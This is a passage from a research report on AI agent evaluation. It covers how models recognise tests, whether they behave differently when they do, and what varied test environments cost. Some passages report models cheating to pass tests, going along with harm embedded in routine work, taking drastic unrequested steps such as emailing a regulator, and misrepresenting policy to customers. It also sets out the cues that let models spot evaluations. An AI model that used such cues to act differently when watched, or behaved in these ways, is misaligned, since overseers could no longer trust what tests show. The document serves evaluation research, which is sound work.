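| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

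Across the traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of runs correctly. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The similar figures for real and replayed conversations are less surprising, since a replayed conversation is real except for its last reply. The AIME row shows that a model may identify a test when asked but hardly think about it during the task.

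*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a harder mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest among that company's models.

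They also found a weakness in replay. Conversations written by Claude models looked more real to every judge than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained after another model rewrote up to nine messages at the end. The earlier messages keep the old model's style. This could matter to a company like Meituan, which replaced one developer's model with its own.

### Realism and behaviour

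Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. Researchers have mainly studied this with Meridian Labs' Petri, because they can make its scenarios more realistic and see what changes. Most of them measure realism by showing a judge one test transcript and one real one. The win rate is how often the judge picks the test transcript as more realistic, so a perfect imitation would score 50%.

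In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. In the scenarios, the model had to fix a bug but could not pass one of the tests without cheating.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model itself to improve the test. Each time the auditor drafts a message or tool result, a copy of the target points out what looks fake, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy picks the more realistic version. Four drafts produced this way are then compared in a knockout.

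| Study | Target model | Realism win rate | Change in bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% → 32.8% | No significant change |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | Increase |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | Increase |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | Increase |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | Decrease |

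Ahlqvist and colleagues found that rewriting the scenarios to be more realistic also made them longer, subtler and more gradual, a simpler explanation for the increases than that models behave well when they recognise a test. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt requests for harm but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's bad behaviour had consisted largely of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios no longer provoked. The researchers also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer hints to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

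Realism was still low in all five rows. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident either that it is in a test or that it is not. An experiment that makes an obvious test slightly less obvious would not detect such a model.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, in tests and in comparable production situations. All six models did worse in the tests, so the sim-to-real gap *G* (the test score minus the real one) was negative. One would expect a positive *G* from models that behave well when watched.

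Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured raised their success substantially, and giving them a wrong description lowered it. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. An agent might, for example, take a locked folder for a test of ingenuity when it is a test of restraint. This could explain why one added line sharply cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's experiment. The line stated that the benchmark was about agent behaviour, which hints at what it measures.

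Results from other experiments differ on how much recognition matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes adjusting models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested, and reports that awareness can make a model either safer or more likely to comply with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

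### Does randomization hide the signs of a test?

Randomizing a feature makes it a weaker sign of a test, but it stops being a sign only if it is as common in the test as in real use. Suppose that every simulated customer gives an order number in the first message, while only 10% of real customers do, and that the agent initially considers a test and a real conversation equally likely.

| Simulated customers who give the number at once | Chance of a test if the number is there | Chance of a test if it is not |
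|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |

Tossing a coin to decide whether each test customer is angry barely helps when the real frequency of anger is known. Matching that frequency completely removes this sign of a test, but combinations of features must match too. If test customers are angry as often as real ones but never because of an outage, a model could still recognise the test from their anger.

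Some signs of a test are not parameters that a program can randomize. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to fix the wording of simulated users by giving the auditor a second language model, which had many real user messages in its prompt to imitate. This generator raised the win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, but did not make whole conversations more realistic. The judge cited unnatural users less often (in 7% of comparisons, down from 21%), but still cited the harmful subject and a story that developed too neatly. A program that randomizes the names, languages and delays in a refund test could leave the same plot in every run, much as CoinRun's generator always left the coin in the same place.

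Hiding format cues may also matter less over time. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that a common method of detecting evaluation awareness inside models mostly responds to benchmark format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely more on context.

A task can reveal that a run is a test, even in a perfect environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the task from that of the environment by running ordinary programming tasks, taken from real use, in a simulated copy of Claude Code. The Claude models they tested could hardly tell these runs from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The same models easily recognised runs that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Newer models seem harder to fool even on ordinary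 tasks, although this comparison is between two studies that used different simulations and real transcripts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding sessions, their best single method had a win rate below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

A test may be harmed less when a model recognises it from the task than when it recognises it from the environment. Souly and colleagues argue that a model that finds a task suspicious in a test would probably find it suspicious in real use too. Kissane and colleagues saw signs of this when Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations about harmful subjects to be less realistic than ordinary ones. In a more serious example, Mythos 5 believed that the real internet was a simulation. Deliberately making rare conditions common therefore does not have to spoil a test, provided that each run looks like a real occurrence of the condition. An order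 database with only three customers would be a problem, because no real shop looks like that.

None of these studies compared how well models recognise a test in a randomized environment and in a fixed one. A tester could compare them by asking the agent to classify transcripts from both, along with transcripts from deployment, as test or real.

### Replay or randomization

The two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses.

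| | Replay | Randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Source of conditions | Recent conversations | Ranges that the tester chooses |
| Frequency of failures | Estimated directly, if users behave as before | Unknown without data on how common each condition is |
| Very rare conditions | Usually missing | As common as the tester wants |
| A new tool or new kind of customer | Missing until people use it | Available if someone thinks of it |
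| Customer's response to the new agent | Missing when only one reply is replayed | A simulated customer can respond |
| Signs of a test | Few in the conversation, more if tools are simulated | Usually many |

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The refund agent's mistake, which occurs once in 20,000 conversations, would be common enough to measure. A company with 20,000 conversations a day could replay ten days of them and expect to see the mistake about ten times, provided that the replay reproduces whatever causes it. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 2% chance of appearing in the same replay.

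Replay can also cover rarer failures. The deployment simulation paper suggests drawing risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is another use of importance sampling. A tester could also replay a real conversation up to the point where the agent issues a refund, then randomize what the payment service does next. The customer, the order and the earlier messages would be real, and only the fault would be artificial. Repeating this over many conversations would show how often the agent issues the refund twice after a timeout, and in which situations.

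A company deploying its first agent has no past agent conversations to replay. It could use conversations between customers and human staff, but customers may write differently to a machine. It would have to start with guessed ranges and replace them with recorded frequencies as real conversations accumulate.

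## What varied test environments cost

A team that varies its test environments pays to build them, run the agent in them, check the results, and isolate the agent from real systems. Researchers have published many figures for what it costs to build environments and run agents in them, some evidence on checking, and almost nothing on isolation.

### Building environments

A generated environment costs between a few cents and about a dollar. Li and colleagues paid $80 in model fees for 1,040 environments, or about 8 cents each. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) produced 1,118 imitation apps for $302. About 17% of them failed the system's own checks, so each one that passed cost about 33 cents. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 per environment and 6 cents for each scenario set in it. The environments that *ToolHazard* (2026) generates for security tests cost 59 cents each, mostly for repeatedly testing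 the generated tools.

Environments made by people cost far more than generated ones. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that sell training environments. The usual price was $200 to $2,000 per task. Copying a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. These are sellers' prices, which include many rounds of changes to stop models from cheating the grader. The fees for using a model to generate an environment don't cover that kind of work.

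Li and colleagues claim that their environments cost 13,800 times less than hand-written ones. Theirs cost about 8 cents each, so a hand-written one would cost about $1,060, or $530 an hour given their estimate of two hours' work. At $50 an hour, the ratio would be about 1,300. Their $80 total also excludes the original work on the simulated services, such as email and calendars, which they took from an existing benchmark. Simulating a refund desk would require similar work, but a company can spread the cost over many environments. If a copy of the order system costs $20,000 and the company uses it for 200 tasks with 20 perturbations each, it adds $5 to the cost of each of the 4,000 environments.

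### Running agents

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens per run. They ran each combination only once. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), eight repeats would have cost about $320,000.

Costs vary widely around the average. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives a median cost of 44 cents for an airline customer-service task and $3.26 for a programming task, with one agent costing $32 per programming task. Cost also depends on the software around the model. On a set of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for one combination of model and software and $1,577 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Published costs call for some caution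 because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which reconstructed costs from 58,197 of the leaderboard's records, found that inconsistent accounting distorts comparisons between agents.

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on seven benchmarks, for a total of more than 400,000 runs and 5 billion tokens. That is about 12,500 tokens per run, but nearly all the averages they report for recent models are higher, so the total is a poor basis for a budget. Their main result concerns the software that runs the model. They replaced each benchmark's usual program with a common one and kept the tasks and the rules for success.

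| Model and task | Original software | Common software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, databases | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail service (τ²-bench) | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o, retail service (τ-bench) | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, retail service (τ-bench) | 20.0% | 55.7% |

Some scores rose and others fell, and the two models on τ-bench swapped ranks. Some of DeepSeek's drop may come from the common program's 20-step limit, since about a quarter of the model's failures across the study were runs that reached it.

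Zhu and colleagues also compared live web pages with saved copies. Scores were 7 to 38 points higher with the saved copies in all four comparisons. For one model, using saved copies cut the input from 126,900 to 16,900 tokens per task. The researchers warn against attributing the whole difference to changes in the live web, because the saved pages were cleaner and contained different material.

These shifts make a perturbation test more expensive, because a company cannot use a published score as its baseline and has to pay for unperturbed runs in its own software.

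### A budget for 20,000 runs

Suppose a company tests its refund agent on 200 tasks with 20 perturbations each and runs every combination five times, for a total of 20,000 runs. Suppose also that a short run uses 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, in line with Zhu and colleagues' figures for retail service. The input is large because the model rereads the conversation at every step. The cost estimate uses the token prices that Kapoor and colleagues list for September 2025. It excludes discounts for repeated text and the cost of simulating the customer.

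Hugging Face's article gives two starting points for estimating the cost of day-long tasks. In MLE-bench, 75 attempts at machine-learning competitions, each lasting 24 hours, cost about $5,500. In PaperBench, a 12-hour attempt to reproduce a research paper cost about $400 in model fees and $18 in computing, plus $66 for grading. The last row doubles PaperBench's model and computing costs to cover a full day.

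| Kind of run | Cost per run | Cost of 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, Gemini 2.0 Flash prices | $0.012 | $240 |
| Short, GPT-5 prices | $0.175 | $3,500 |
| Short, Claude Opus 4.1 prices | $1.88 | $37,500 |
| Day-long, based on MLE-bench | $73 | $1.5 million |
| Day-long, based on PaperBench | $902 | $18 million |

All these prices are for models that now have successors. Li and colleagues estimate that runs of their own short tasks cost 3 to 8 cents each on the newer GPT-5.4, which would bring the budget to between $600 and $1,500. So most companies could afford the short test, but few could afford the long one. At the MLE-bench price, the $37,500 in the third row would buy only about 500 day-long runs.

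### What the budget can detect

Each perturbation gets 1,000 runs, and the company needs another 1,000 unperturbed runs for comparison. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the unperturbed runs. The table shows the increase in failure rate that the company would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold. This increase depends on *r*, the correlation between repeats of the same task. With five repeats per task, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 4*r*) independent runs.

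| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | Detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance decides) | 1,000 | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 333 | 7.5 points |
| 1 (the task decides) | 200 | 10 points |

The company can detect somewhat smaller differences by comparing each task with its own perturbed version, which keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from affecting the comparison. But with 20 perturbations, it should expect about one false alarm at the 5% threshold. A threshold strict enough to prevent that raises the smallest detectable difference from 4 points to about 6.

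Running 1,000 tasks once each would cost the same in model fees as running 200 tasks five times, and would avoid the loss from correlated repeats. Generating the 800 extra tasks at 8 cents each would cost about $64, whereas making them by hand would cost at least $160,000. Cheap generation is therefore most useful for replacing repeats with new tasks. The company would still need to rerun the failures to rule out bad luck.

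Varied test environments still miss rare failures unless a perturbation triggers them. If the outcome of a run depends only on the task, 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%, five times the 0.3% limit for independent runs.

### Testing 1,000 agents together

If each of the 20,000 runs contained 1,000 agents, the cost at GPT-5's prices would rise from $3,500 to $3.5 million. If the company instead limited the test to 20,000 agents in total, it would have only 20 groups, and finding no failures in 20 groups is compatible with a failure that occurs in 14% of groups. Catching a failure that affects 5% of groups requires 59 groups, which would cost about $10,000 for short tasks and $4.3 million for day-long ones.

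Communication between agents adds to the cost. If each of about 1,000 agents posts a 100-token message and reads everyone else's once, each agent reads another 100,000 tokens, which doubles the input for a short task. Showing a prepared message board to one live agent would avoid most of this expense.

### Falling prices and longer tasks

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, after one year the $3,500 test would cost about $270 with a model of the same ability. A company that keeps upgrading to the best model does not get this saving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score was falling quickly while the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose.

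Tasks are also getting longer. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts typical transcripts at 20,000 tokens for an older programming benchmark and 100,000 for the newest training tasks, and cites growth of about fivefold a year. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in large numbers. If cost rose in line with length, fivefold growth would cancel less than half of a year's 13-fold price cut, but cost can rise faster than length. An agent that rereads its whole history at every step reads about 25 times as much when it takes five times as many steps, although discounts for repeated text reduce the difference. Using 13 agents instead of one would cancel the year's price cut even if tasks stayed the same length.

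Limiting the compute for each run can save money, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes both an agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

### Checking the results

If a tenth of the 20,000 runs fail, somebody has 2,000 failures to explain. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, reading them all would cost $20,000, nearly six times the $3,500 for the runs. Suppose the failures come from 30 distinct faults. The cost per fault found is then

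(running cost + review cost) / distinct confirmed faults = $23,500 / 30 ≈ $780

If a program could group similar failures correctly, a person could read five from each group and the cost per fault would fall to about $170.

Many reported failures are not the agent's fault. Of 116 suspicious verdicts rechecked in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents in simulated phone calls, 43 were false failures and one was a false pass. In a separate sample of 72 calls, half passes and half failures, every verdict was correct. A company that checks only suspicious verdicts would therefore overestimate its rate of false failures. Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, although these obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures.

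Models can reduce how much people have to read. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a model flagged 443 of 1,533 test items as possibly defective. People confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of the flagged items they read, depending on the group, and found no wrong answers or faulty reference replies in 119 unflagged items. These defects were in the test rather than in an agent, so the rates may differ for agent failures.

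An apparent false alarm can be a real error of another kind. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) covers questions about documents, where the researchers had planted particular false claims. Reviewers read 25 answers that a model judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim, and found a different error in 22 of them.

Reviewing only failed runs misses the runs that should have failed but passed. Li and colleagues checked 52 runs in which an agent had worked hard but scored badly. They found no grading errors, but this check could not show whether other agents had passed when they shouldn't have. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes an Uber system for training customer-support agents. When the grader checked only the outcome, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the runs it rewarded. For example, a refund agent might pay the right amount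 but tell the customer something false about the policy. Some of the review budget therefore has to go to runs that passed.

### Securing the test

Tests have already reached real companies through a misconfigured connection, and there seems to be no published figure for the cost of preventing this. Kapoor and colleagues come closest, reporting that setting up a single benchmark could take a week of one person's time. They also had to build their own system for running agents on hundreds of separate virtual machines, which they describe as a significant engineering project but do not price. *How to staff the engineering under an RL roadmap*, by the staffing firm A.Team, lists some of the work: controlling network access for each task, keeping passwords out of transcripts, and stopping one run from observing another.

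The cost depends on how realistic the test is. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on one Mac and could cut most environments off from the internet because the services were simulated. A refund agent that calls a payment company's real test server needs a network connection, and somebody has to make sure the agent can't use it to reach anything else. If that work took a month of engineering at $15,000, it would cost over four times as much as the short runs, but only 1% as much as the cheaper day-long runs.

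### Random variation, search or replay

Search costs more per run than random variation because the company also pays for the auditor. Search is cheaper overall when the company saves more from doing fewer runs than it spends on the auditor and setup.

Suppose the agent always fails under a condition that random variation produces once in 1,000 runs. A 95% chance of finding the failure then takes about 3,000 runs. Suppose also that a search needs a tenth as many runs, but each run costs three times as much and the search costs $5,000 in engineering to set up.

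| | Random variation | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Short task, $0.175 per ordinary run | $525 | $5,160 |
| Day-long task, $73 per ordinary run | $220,000 | $71,000 |

With short tasks, the company should run more of them instead of searching, unless it already has a working auditor, which brings the cost of the search down to about $160. With day-long tasks, the search saves more than it costs. The tenfold reduction is a guess. Uesato and colleagues measured much larger reductions, but for simulated cars and humanoids.

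Replay is cheap because each conversation needs only one new reply. At GPT-5's prices, $3,500 buys 200,000 replies that each use 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, excluding the cost of grading. The once-in-20,000 mistake would occur about ten times in those replies, if it appears in a single reply. The 20,000 perturbed runs, which cost the same, would produce it about once if it occurred purely by chance, but up to 1,000 times if one of the perturbations triggered it.

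No published study seems to have compared all three methods on the same software agent, with the same budget, by counting the distinct failures that people confirmed. Most research on cheaper agent tests aims to rank agents instead. Ndzomga found that agents could still be ranked well using only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. That filter discards tasks that agents nearly always pass, which is where a rare failure would be. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting a run's outcome before it ends, so it could stop an agent working through a backlog of 300 claims before the agent makes a mistake on the fortieth.
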